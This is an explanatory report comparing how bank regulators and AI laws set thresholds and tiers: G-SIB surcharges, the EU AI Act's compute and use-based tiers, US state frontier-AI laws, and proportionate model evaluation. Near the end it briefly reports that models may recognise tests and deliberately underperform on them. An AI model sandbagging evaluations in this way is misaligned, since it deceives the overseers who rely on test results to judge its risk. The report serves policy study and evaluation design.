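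### Several indicators at once

A bank has a harder time adjusting its numbers to avoid a higher tier when the tier depends on five of them instead of one. How much this helps depends on how the rule combines the numbers. If any single indicator can trigger a tier, each new indicator adds another cliff. Lakeside, for example, moved up two categories because of $4 billion in foreign deposits. A weighted score avoids separate thresholds for each indicator but requires someone to choose the weights.

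Short-term wholesale funding shows how hard that is. Method 2 currently divides this funding by risk-weighted assets. Suppose two banks each have $100 billion of it, but one has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and the other has $1.5 trillion. They score 70 and 23 points, although each might have to sell the same amount of assets in a run. A bank can also lower its score by making more risky loans, because those loans increase its risk-weighted assets. The Fed would instead multiply the amount of funding by a fixed coefficient, so both banks would get the same score.

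The Fed would also correct the weight, which it set in 2015 with little data. It meant this funding to make up 20% of the total score, but the true share has been about 30% ever since. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about the change to the denominator, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. They split because the first two, as big lenders, have far more risk-weighted assets to divide by. Each side can make a respectable argument about risk for the position that lowers its own surcharge.

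More indicators can't help with a risk that none of them measures, such as SVB's uninsured deposits.

### Indexing the line to the economy

Fixed dollar amounts shrink in relative terms. If the economy grows by 5% a year including inflation, a line at $100 billion will catch banks half as large, relative to the economy, after about 14 years. Indexing prevents this by adjusting the threshold automatically. In method 2 the thresholds are scores, so the Fed would adjust the coefficients instead:

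new coefficient = starting coefficient × (G at the start / G now),

where G is average nominal GDP (the value of national output at current prices) over three years. If GDP grows by 5%, a bank whose indicators also grow by 5% keeps its score. One that grows by 8% sees a score of 600 rise to about 617.

The three-year average makes the adjustment smoother but slower. If GDP growth jumps from 4% to 10% for a year, the average rises by only about 6%, so a bank that grew at the same rate as GDP would briefly look more important. The Fed also wouldn't raise the coefficients when average GDP falls, because raising them would require banks to hold more capital during a recession.

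The choice of index matters more than these details. The Fed asked for comment on using consumer prices instead of GDP. Consumer prices usually rise more slowly, so a bank that grew in line with the economy would still see its score go up. The Fed prefers GDP because it thinks a bank of a given size can do less damage to a larger economy.

That reasoning suits G-SIBs but not every threshold. Bradford's case for exempting small firms depends on a fixed cost of compliance, and his break-even size, FC / (β − α), changes only if one of its terms does. Inflation raises the salary of the extra accountant, so the exemption should rise with prices. Real economic growth doesn't by itself raise FC, so it gives no reason to raise the exemption further. A regulator could sensibly index small-bank exemptions to prices and systemic thresholds to GDP.

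US regulators are moving towards several indexes at once, though not on that principle. The agencies' other capital proposals would adjust certain dollar thresholds for consumer price inflation every two years. Bowman is also preparing a plan to adjust the dollar thresholds in the Fed's own rules every five years. Some of those thresholds have not changed in four decades, according to EconoTimes.

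### The dispute over catching up

Indexing a threshold to future growth preserves an earlier decision about where to set it. Most of the debate is about raising a threshold to make up for past growth, which removes duties from firms that have them today. In a statement the Federal Reserve (2026) published in March, Governor Christopher Waller treated these as separate questions and supported both changes. He thought the failure to index had imposed "excessively stringent capital requirements" on the largest banks.

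The Fed proposes to divide the surcharge's method 2 coefficients by 1.2, except the one for wholesale funding. It chose 1.2 by comparing method 2 with the international method, which measures banks' share of global activity. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the total score of the eight G-SIBs rose by 18% under method 2 and fell by 3% under the international method. The Fed attributes the gap of about 20 percentage points to growth in the economy and the financial system. A bank with 420 points from the affected indicators would drop to 350, which would lower its capital requirement by about $3.5 billion if it has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets.

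The large banks want a larger adjustment than the proposal makes. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026) of the Financial Services Forum argue in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* that the coefficients should reflect the whole 91% rise in nominal GDP since the Fed calibrated them. The average US surcharge would then fall from 2.7% to 1.7%, rather than to the 2.3% they expect under the proposal. Basel's method gives 1.4%. Campbell and colleagues also point out that the Fed promised in 2015 to review the coefficients periodically.

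Their own figures weaken the case for the full 91%. They calculate that a US bank with a constant share of global activity would have seen its size score under method 2 rise by 29%. (The growth was much larger in euros, but the dollar gained value in the meantime.) Dividing by 1.91 would therefore leave that bank with a score about a third lower than when the rule began, although its global importance hadn't changed. The right adjustment depends on whether a bank is compared with the American economy or with other banks, and the Fed uses other banks to adjust for past growth and the economy to adjust for future growth.

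The same argument has also been made about the four US categories. In January 2026 Bowman suggested raising their thresholds in line with nominal GDP. *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, a Risk.net analysis, puts the increase at 41.8%. The $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion thresholds would rise to about $142 billion, $355 billion and $993 billion. Five banks would leave Category III, and Synchrony and Flagstar would no longer count as large banks. A later count by Walker (2026), *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*, lists Deutsche Bank's US business and American Express among the biggest beneficiaries.

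Supporters say these banks crossed the lines, or came close, because of inflation and economic growth. In June, two bank lobby groups called an update "urgently necessary" and asked for automatic indexing afterwards (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds*, 2026). Bowman told Congress the same month that the Fed was updating its thresholds to reflect growth and inflation and to spare "small, low-risk banks" (Roland, *US Fed updating regulatory, supervisory thresholds, Bowman says*, 2026).

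The objection to indexing is that banks between the old line and the new one would get lighter duties without anyone having found them safe. Indexing assumes the original line was right. If the 2019 lines were already too high, as critics of tailoring concluded from SVB, raising them by 42% would keep them too high.

Critics also look at the total reduction in capital. According to Banking Dive, the largest banks would have to hold 4.8% less capital once the surcharge and stress-test changes are counted, and banks in Categories III and IV would have to hold 5.2% less. *Courting Crisis* (Money and Banking, 2026) says the March proposals would "substantially weaken" capital rules for the largest banks. Barr (2026), the only governor to vote against the proposals, wrote in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* that he supported many of the provisions but none of the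 three proposals as a whole.

Both sides are partly right. A fixed threshold does become stricter over time without anyone deciding that it should. But a catch-up increase changes the oversight of today's banks, so it should come with evidence about them, such as how banks between $100 billion and $142 billion compare with SVB in uninsured deposits and interest-rate risk.

Some recent threshold increases far exceed economic growth. In December 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising the line for its "heightened standards" from $50 billion to $700 billion. Critics quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OCC’s Bank Threshold Change Puts System at Risk, Critics Warn* (2026) say this endangers the banking system. Adjusting the $50 billion line for GDP growth since 2012 would raise it to about $96 billion, so the rest of the increase needs a separate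 justification.

Raising a threshold can also deprive regulators of information. Walker (2026) reports in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* that raising the threshold to €350 billion would remove 60% of the additional banks that report data for the G-SIB exercise. Those reports help supervisors see which banks are growing towards the G-SIB list.

Regulators can instead review thresholds at fixed intervals. The Australian Institute of Company Directors asked APRA, Australia's bank regulator, to adjust its thresholds at least every two to three years for inflation, asset growth and changes in the industry (submission summarised in AICD, 2026). A review can consider risk, which a formula can't, but it depends on someone carrying it out. The Fed made its promise in 2015, proposed changes in 2023 that it is now withdrawing, and still uses the original coefficients.

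### Time to comply

APRA plans a formal three-tier system. The top tier would start at A$300 billion in assets, and the threshold for the middle tier would rise from A$20 billion to A$30 billion. A bank that moves up a tier would get at least 12 months to meet its new duties, and APRA could allow more time in particular cases.

A notice period gives a bank time to hire staff and build systems in an orderly way, and it gives a bank that briefly crosses the threshold by accident time to drop back below it. The jump in requirements at the threshold stays the same size. As at SVB, the harm from the delay depends on how fast the bank is growing.

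A regulator could make firms start preparing earlier, for instance by requiring a compliance plan at 80% of the threshold. A bank growing at 5% a year would then have about four and a half years to prepare before it crossed. One growing at SVB's pace would have about five months, which is short but better than starting after it has crossed.

Regulators also phase in changes to the duties themselves. One of the March proposals would make Category III and IV banks count most unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds in their capital, which SVB did not have to do. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) gives them five years to adjust. If the phase-in ran in equal yearly steps, a bank with SVB's $1.9 billion of such losses would deduct $380 million in the first year. A long phase-in makes sense for a bank that bought its bonds under the old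 rule, but it gives the weakest banks the most relief.

### Designation by a supervisor

All the fixes so far still use a formula to decide a firm's tier. Alternatively, an official could move a firm to a higher tier based on what is known about it, as the ECB did with Artea. This can catch a site like School Lane without rewriting the law, though it makes oversight somewhat less predictable.

The United States has tried designating firms individually, with no lower tier that applies automatically. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary, place nonbank financial firms under the Fed's supervision. In 2013 and 2014 it designated the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital.

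MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation, partly because the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The Council released GE Capital the same year, after the company sold much of its business and cut its short-term funding, so its designation coincided with a real fall in risk. The Council then released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no firm in the tier.

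Designation also requires officials who are willing to use it, and SVB's supervisors were slow to use the powers they had. The ECB's design allows for this because its power to take over a smaller bank supplements five automatic criteria.

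## How AI laws and company policies sort developers, models and uses

Bank regulators rely mostly on figures from a bank's accounts, while AI rules use four main indicators: what a system is for, how much compute went into training a model, how much revenue the developer earns, and what the model can do. A model is the trained component, such as the one behind a chatbot. A system is the finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The EU regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), although compute is usually the proxy for capability.

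### The EU AI Act's tiers for systems

The AI Act assigns a system to a tier mainly by its intended purpose. EU lawmakers amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table shows the tiers after those changes.

| Tier | Examples | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, apps that make nude images of real people without consent | Nobody may sell or use the system for this purpose | February 2025, and 2 December 2026 for the image ban |
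| High-risk because of its use | Ranking job applicants, marking exams, scoring borrowers | Risk management, good data, documentation, logging, human oversight, a conformity check, registration | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because of the product | AI that keeps a lift or a medical device safe | Broadly the same duties, checked under existing product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, and mark generated content | August 2026 |
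| Minimal | Spam filters, video games | Almost none | – |

No company has to meet the high-risk duties yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but were postponed because the technical standards that companies need and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. Companies whose content generators were already on sale also got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark those systems' output. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the deadlines for the other transparency duties were not extended.

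The transparency duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones, so both apply to a chatbot that interviews job applicants. Companies whose systems are in the minimal tier still have a light duty to help their staff learn about AI. Under the amended Act, they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The delay also makes an existing exemption more valuable. A company that sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the start date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the duties, unless it significantly changes the design. That gives companies a reason to release early and then leave the design alone, even if a redesign would make the system safer. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030.

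The new image ban covers a general image generator only if it can produce nude images of real people as a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against this. Such safeguards therefore keep a general-purpose product out of the prohibited tier.

The amendments left most of the tiers in place. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents this as keeping the law's risk-based approach. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only bought time, because it still demands too much of high-risk systems. The criticism is largely right about the duties, but some products did change tier. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Lawmakers also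 moved industrial machinery out of the main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules.

### The exception that companies apply to themselves

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, policing and border control. A system on the list can still escape the tier. Under Article 6(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, it must not pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must meet at least one of four conditions:

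- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment.
- It only prepares for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

A system that profiles people (uses their personal data to evaluate them) is always high-risk. A hiring tool that only deletes duplicate applications can probably be excepted from the high-risk tier because it performs a narrow procedural task. If the vendor adds a feature that predicts which applicants will stay longest, the tool profiles people and the exception no longer applies.

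The vendor makes this decision itself. It must write down its assessment before release, register the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to authorities on request. The 2026 amendments kept the registration but shortened the form. The vendor must still state which of the four conditions it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. Authorities can still get the full assessment, but rejected applicants and journalists can't see why the vendor thought its tool was harmless.

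This places a lot of trust in a company that saves money by reaching one particular answer. Banks used a similar opportunity before 2008, when they wrote promises to cover losses as "liquidity guarantees". The Commission had until February 2026 to publish guidelines on the exception, but released only a draft, on 19 May, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The law firm Freshfields reads the draft as preventing a company from splitting a high-risk product into several small AI agents and claiming that each performs a procedural task. On this reading, a component can stay outside the tier only if it is genuinely separate and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

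Article 6 also makes the exception easier to narrow than to widen. The Commission *may* add conditions under which a system qualifies if it has reliable evidence that some listed systems are harmless, but it *must* delete a condition if the evidence shows that deleting it is necessary for protection.

### Lighter duties for smaller companies

Company size doesn't change a system's tier, but it changes some of the duties. The 2026 amendments extended several reliefs for small and medium-sized firms, including simplified technical documentation, to "small mid-caps". The definition quoted by the Council of the EU covers companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Small and medium-sized firms with no partner or linked companies can now simplify parts of their quality management system, an option previously limited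 to those with fewer than ten employees.

Lawmakers wanted to soften the jump that a growing company faces when it stops being "small", but they moved part of that jump to a larger company size instead of removing it. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small mid-cap. A company with €150 million in turnover could therefore be fined at most €4.5 million if it has 749 employees, but up to €15 million if it has 750.

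### The EU's compute threshold for models

General-purpose models have their own tiers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This criterion is only indicative, and some models that meet it don't count, such as one trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

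The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore systemic risk. Its developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The EU's Code of Practice gives more detail on the evaluation duties. The Act's open-source exemptions do not apply to these models.

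The guidelines tell a developer to estimate its total compute before the main training run. If it expects to cross the line, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, which can be long before the model exists. It can use the same notification to argue that the model doesn't belong in the tier. The procedure works as follows:

1. The developer submits evidence that the model's abilities don't match those of the most advanced models, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores.
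2. The Commission asks whether these arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. This is also the wording of the Digital Markets Act, under which ByteDance failed.
3. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.
4. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

Safeguards don't help a developer at any of these steps. The Commission considers that a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk, which the developer has to keep managing. Under the image ban, by contrast, safeguards can decide the tier. The difference makes sense because if a developer could leave the top tier by installing safeguards, nobody would have a continuing duty to check that they still worked.

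The threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP, but "high-impact" means matching or exceeding the most advanced models, and the guidelines expect that level to rise. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP may have been near the frontier in 2023 and be far behind it in 2026, yet it still exceeds the threshold, and its developer still has to argue for its removal from the category. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 FLOP and that the Commission had not committed to raising the number, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, while work on the criteria for systemic risk had to wait. The July amendments left the threshold unchanged,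 but the Commission can change it without a new law.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. After six months, a developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. As in the Digital Markets Act, the EU scheme can therefore exempt models above the threshold and include models below it.

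### Who is responsible for a modified model

Many companies adapt a model that someone else trained. If every adaptation created a new model, a company that taught a chatbot its own product catalogue would have to meet the same duties as the original developer. The Commission therefore treats the company as the developer of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is compute:

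compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used for the original model.

For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is a third of that, 2 × 10^25. A company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it must instead use a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. Since the training compute is normally above the threshold, a company that lacks the figure gets a stricter cutoff than one that has it. This seems sensible, because otherwise a company would gain by not asking for the figure.

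A company whose changes to an ordinary model pass the compute threshold has duties only for those changes. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified version does too, and the company must meet all the duties for that tier. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission calls the threshold high and expects most fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) to stay below it. But with only a tiny fraction of that compute, fine-tuning can remove a model's refusal to help with weapons. The threshold would miss this change, and the Commission would have to rely on the broader criterion of a significant change in systemic risk.

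The original developer can't use the rule for its own modifications, because all its further training counts as part of the same model and adds to that model's compute total.

### Compute and revenue in American state laws

California, New York and Illinois combine two indicators, training compute and revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes later fine-tuning. Whoever trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and a *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Including affiliates prevents a company from avoiding the large-developer category by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. The Dodd-Frank thresholds similarly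 count a whole banking group.

All frontier developers in California must publish a short report when they release a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report to the state on the risks of using their models internally. The statute's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply to large developers.

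New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 set the threshold for large developers at $100 million in training compute spending. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced this with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

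Here compute indicates risk, and revenue indicates what a company can afford. Bradford's argument about fixed costs supports using revenue, because an audit costs a small developer roughly as much as a large one. But a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales. New York's original indicator would have covered a start-up that spent billions of investors' money on training and sold nothing, but the final one doesn't.

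Unlike the EU's cautious rule for small banks, the state laws lean towards lighter oversight, because a developer below *either* threshold is exempt from the heavier duties.

The EU and California also treat modified models differently. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model that someone else trained with 8 × 10^25. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the developer of a model with systemic risk because it used more than a third of the original training compute (about 2.7 × 10^25). The total, 1.1 × 10^26, is also above the threshold in California's SB 53. But whether a company is a frontier developer under that law depends on how much compute it used itself, so this company apparently isn't one.

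California's law doesn't adjust either threshold automatically. A state agency must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature.

### Capability thresholds that companies set for themselves

The leading AI companies sort their models by what tests show they can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and also covers harmful manipulation and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

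| Company | Threshold for weapons | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningfully helps novices make a known biological or chemical threat. Critical: helps experts develop a new and highly dangerous one | High: like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| Google DeepMind | Gives actors with few or moderate resources enough help to add substantially to expected severe harm | Substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the historical rate |
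| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make such weapons, with a further threshold for expert teams and new weapons | Greatly speeds up AI progress, whether the company observes this or expects it |

A higher level brings heavier safeguards, mainly against misuse and theft of the model. At OpenAI, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. Most of the EU's duties also start to matter at release, so the Critical requirements can apply earlier than the law does. But OpenAI can relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Its burden then depends partly on what others do, as a G-SIB's score does.

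These thresholds are closer to the actual risk than compute or revenue, but they are harder to check. A company runs or commissions the tests, interprets them and decides whether its model has crossed the line. The research threshold is especially open to judgment, and leaves much more room for disagreement than a measure like a bank's total assets. METR, which evaluates AI models, said in November 2026 that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's work. Anthropic announced that month that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

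California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. Company thresholds are therefore no longer purely voluntary, but each company still chooses its own tiers and can write a weak framework that is easy to follow.

### Three invented developers

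The schemes can give very different results for the same company. Suppose all three of these developers sell in the EU and the United States:

- **Sift** has 40 employees and sells a program that ranks job applicants. It built the program by lightly fine-tuning another company's model.
- **Juniper** is a start-up with $80 million in revenue. It trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but inefficiently, so the model is about two years behind the best ones.
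- **Basalt** belongs to an industrial group with $4 billion in revenue. It trained a general-purpose model very efficiently with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The model could help a novice make a known biological weapon.

| Developer | EU, by use | EU, by compute | State laws | Company-style capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sift | High-risk from December 2027, with reliefs for small firms | Not the developer of a model | Not covered | Below all of them |
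| Juniper | Depends on how customers use the model | Systemic risk, unless it rebuts the presumption | Frontier developer in California, but not a large one | Below all of them |
| Basalt | Depends on how customers use the model | Ordinary duties, unless the Commission designates it | Not covered | Above the first weapons threshold |

Sift's results are compatible because the rules address different harms. The EU's high-risk tier is meant to protect job applicants from unfair decisions, while the state laws and company frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes, which a program that ranks CVs is unlikely to cause.

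The results for Juniper and Basalt conflict because the schemes are meant to identify the same danger. Juniper's fairly harmless model is in the EU's top tier. Juniper could submit its poor benchmark scores to the Commission, but the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and this one exceeds it twentyfold. If Juniper's revenue rises to $510 million, it becomes a large frontier developer the following year and must publish a safety framework, even if the model hasn't changed.

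Basalt has the most dangerous model but some of the lightest duties. Its group has plenty of revenue, but SB 53 doesn't cover it because it used too little compute. In the EU, it doesn't have to notify the Commission or test the model for biological risks. The Commission could designate the model, but it would first have to learn what the model can do, perhaps from the scientific panel. Under OpenAI's framework, the model would be rated High and would need safeguards before release. But Basalt hasn't adopted such a framework, and no law requires it to.

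### Is the AI Act really risk-based?

Ebers argues that important parts of the AI Act are not truly risk-based, and Basalt and Juniper illustrate one of his complaints. He criticises the lack of evidence and of a risk-benefit analysis, and he doubts that the 10^25 FLOP threshold was ever an estimate of risk. He attributes the threshold mainly to lobbying by France and Germany on behalf of their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

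He also objects to the closed list of high-risk uses. A tool that finds duplicates in a dataset can fall under Annex III just because of the sector it is used in, and its vendor then has to justify an exemption. A health app that doesn't legally count as a medical device may escape the high-risk tier even though it could harm patients. Simple rule-based software can face the same duties as unpredictable machine learning. And because the Act applies alongside older laws, a manufacturer may have to meet two overlapping sets of rules. The 2026 amendments partly reduce this overlap by moving machinery to its own regime and letting the Commission remove duplicate duties for other products.

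He also objects, more fundamentally, that risk comes in degrees and regulators usually assess it for society as a whole, whereas a fundamental right protects each individual, and an act either violates it or doesn't. On this view, a law can't grade discrimination as it would grade the danger of a lift. This is a serious problem for tiers based on expected harm, but less so for tiers that only set how much checking a company must do beforehand. A regulator can inspect hiring tools more closely than spam filters without suggesting that minor discrimination is acceptable.

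Claudio Novelli and four co-authors proposed a more precise method in *AI Risk Assessment* (2024). They wanted regulators to grade risk by realistic scenarios instead of broad areas of use, and borrowed a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The framework breaks a risk down into the hazard, the people exposed to it, their vulnerability, and how well others can respond. The assessor also considers what drives each factor and how different risks interact. A proportionality test then weighs competing values, such as an applicant's right to equal treatment and an employer's freedom to run its business.

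A bakery might use Sift's program to sort 12 applications, which the owner reads anyway. A supermarket chain in a region with few other employers might use it to automatically reject 50,000 people a year. The hazard, a biased ranking, is the same in both cases, but in the second, exposure and vulnerability are much higher and nobody is likely to notice the mistakes. The Act puts the program in the same tier either way.

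The main argument for simple categories is practical. Sift has to design its program before it knows who will buy it, so a tier that depended on the customer could change with every sale. Someone would also have to write the scenarios, and Sift would have a reason to choose ones with low-risk customers, such as bakeries. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models make a similar point about the work involved, since many companies must determine whether the rules apply to them and need conditions that are "simple to check". The General Court accepted similar reasoning when Amazon asked for case-by-case assessment. Kaplow's argument for rules also applies, since thousands of companies face the same question.

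But Kaplow's argument is about who should do the analysis, and it doesn't justify skipping it. The Commission can amend Annex III and the conditions for the exception, and it could use scenarios to decide which uses to add or remove. It would then do the careful assessment once, and companies would still get a simple list. The method Novelli and his co-authors propose seems more useful for revising that list than for classifying each product. This would also partly answer Ebers's complaint about evidence, since he wants the Commission to use these powers to bring the Act closer to actual risk.

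## Matching the depth of AI evaluation to the risk

A tier determines who has a duty, but the work that duty requires can vary. Under the EU AI Act, every developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, which could mean an afternoon of multiple-choice questions or months of work by outside experts. Regulators can use this flexibility to reduce the effect of a badly placed threshold. Juniper, the start-up whose outdated model exceeds the EU's compute threshold twentyfold, could stay in the top tier but need fairly little testing.

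*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, by Carlos Mougan and 21 colleagues, sets out a method for matching evaluations to risk. It applies the three-part test that EU courts use for laws to the choice of a single evaluation, meaning a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Mougan and eight of the others work at the European AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, but all 22 wrote in a personal capacity.

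### Choosing one evaluation

An evaluation is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria. The evaluation should be realistic, reproducing obstacles such as incomplete information. It should be sensitive enough to detect meaningful differences between models, which rules out tests that all models pass or all models fail. It should be specific to the risk, and it should be rigorous, so that its results are valid and reliable. An evaluation can meet each criterion to varying degrees, so someone has to decide case by case how much is enough.

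An evaluation passes the necessity step if no other gives at least as much information for less burden. Burden includes the cost of developing and running the test, and its intrusiveness, for example when testers need access to sensitive parts of the model or interrupt the service. The next step, balance, is to judge whether the information from an evaluation is worth its burden. If it clearly isn't, a less informative evaluation with a lower burden may be better.

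A chart in the article plots effectiveness against burden. Each curve represents a testing method, and each point on it is one way of running that method, for instance with more tasks or better software tools for the model. Points below a minimum level of effectiveness are unsuitable. The necessary evaluations lie on the Pareto frontier, where no other option would give the same information with less burden. The regulator picks one of these.

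Suppose a regulator could score information from 0 to 100 and required at least 30. It might have these invented options:

| Evaluation | Burden | Information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short quiz | €20,000 | 20 | Unsuitable |
| Long quiz | €60,000 | 35 | On the frontier |
| 10 practical tasks | €150,000 | 32 | Unnecessary, since the long quiz beats it |
| 50 practical tasks | €300,000 | 60 | On the frontier |
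| Small simulated attack | €700,000 | 55 | Unnecessary, since the 50 tasks beat it |
| Large simulated attack | €1.5 million | 80 | On the frontier |

Going from the long quiz to the 50 tasks adds 25 points for €240,000, or €9,600 a point. Going on to the large simulation adds 20 points for €1.2 million, or €60,000 a point. If the regulator thinks a point is worth €30,000, it should require the 50 tasks. For a model that looks more dangerous, a point might be worth €100,000, which would justify the large simulation.

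Mougan and colleagues accept that one test may be more informative than another about some aspects of a risk and less informative about others, and that results depend on sampling and set-up. They want researchers to publish the burden and effectiveness of their tests so that regulators can compare them. But GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' biological evaluations are currently difficult to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

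The necessity step rules out few tests when they differ in several ways at once, because few are clearly worse than an alternative. The choice then depends on the balancing step, which EU judges rarely examine closely, so a developer would find it difficult to overturn the regulator's choice.

### Cheap tests first

Mougan and colleagues illustrate the method with the example of a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing test suites.

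| Suite | What it tests | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploiting flaws that the testers inserted, with the relevant code pointed out | Lowest, with a simple set-up and cheap runs |
| BountyBench | Tasks from several stages of an attack, in conditions close to those of human experts | Higher, because testers must set up several systems |
| CyberGym | Finding and exploiting flaws in a large, varied set of real software | Apparently the highest, because of the number of tasks |

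All three suites are on the frontier because each is the cheapest way to get some level of information. The regulator might therefore require HonestCyberEval first and ask for the others only if there are signs of higher risk. More generally, evaluators would start with cheap tests and move to more expensive ones when results are unclear or worrying, or when the model passes too easily for the test to be useful. They would stop once they were confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

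A cheap test is informative mainly when the model fails it. Suppose one model in ten could really help an attacker. With the code pointed out, such a model passes 98% of the time, and a harmless one passes half the time. After a failure, the probability that the model is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.4%.

After a pass, it rises from 10% to only about 18%, since many harmless models pass too.

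But a failure is reassuring only if the test brings out what the model can do. If a dangerous model failed the test 30% of the time, perhaps because it refused the task or lacked the right tools, a failure would lower the probability only to about 6%. Models can also recognise tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that they may then underperform on tests of how much they help people, and that this could explain a dip in one result for Claude Opus 4.6.

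### What happens when models pass everything

If harmless models also passed 98% of the time, the probability in that example would stay at 10% whatever the result. Many tests now have this problem. *Section 3*, an online extract from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports perfect scores for that model and Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about frontier models.

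Mougan and colleagues give saturation as one reason to move to a harder test, but they assume a harder one is available. The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that the main version of CyberGym, the most expensive suite in Mougan and colleagues' example, is now saturated too.

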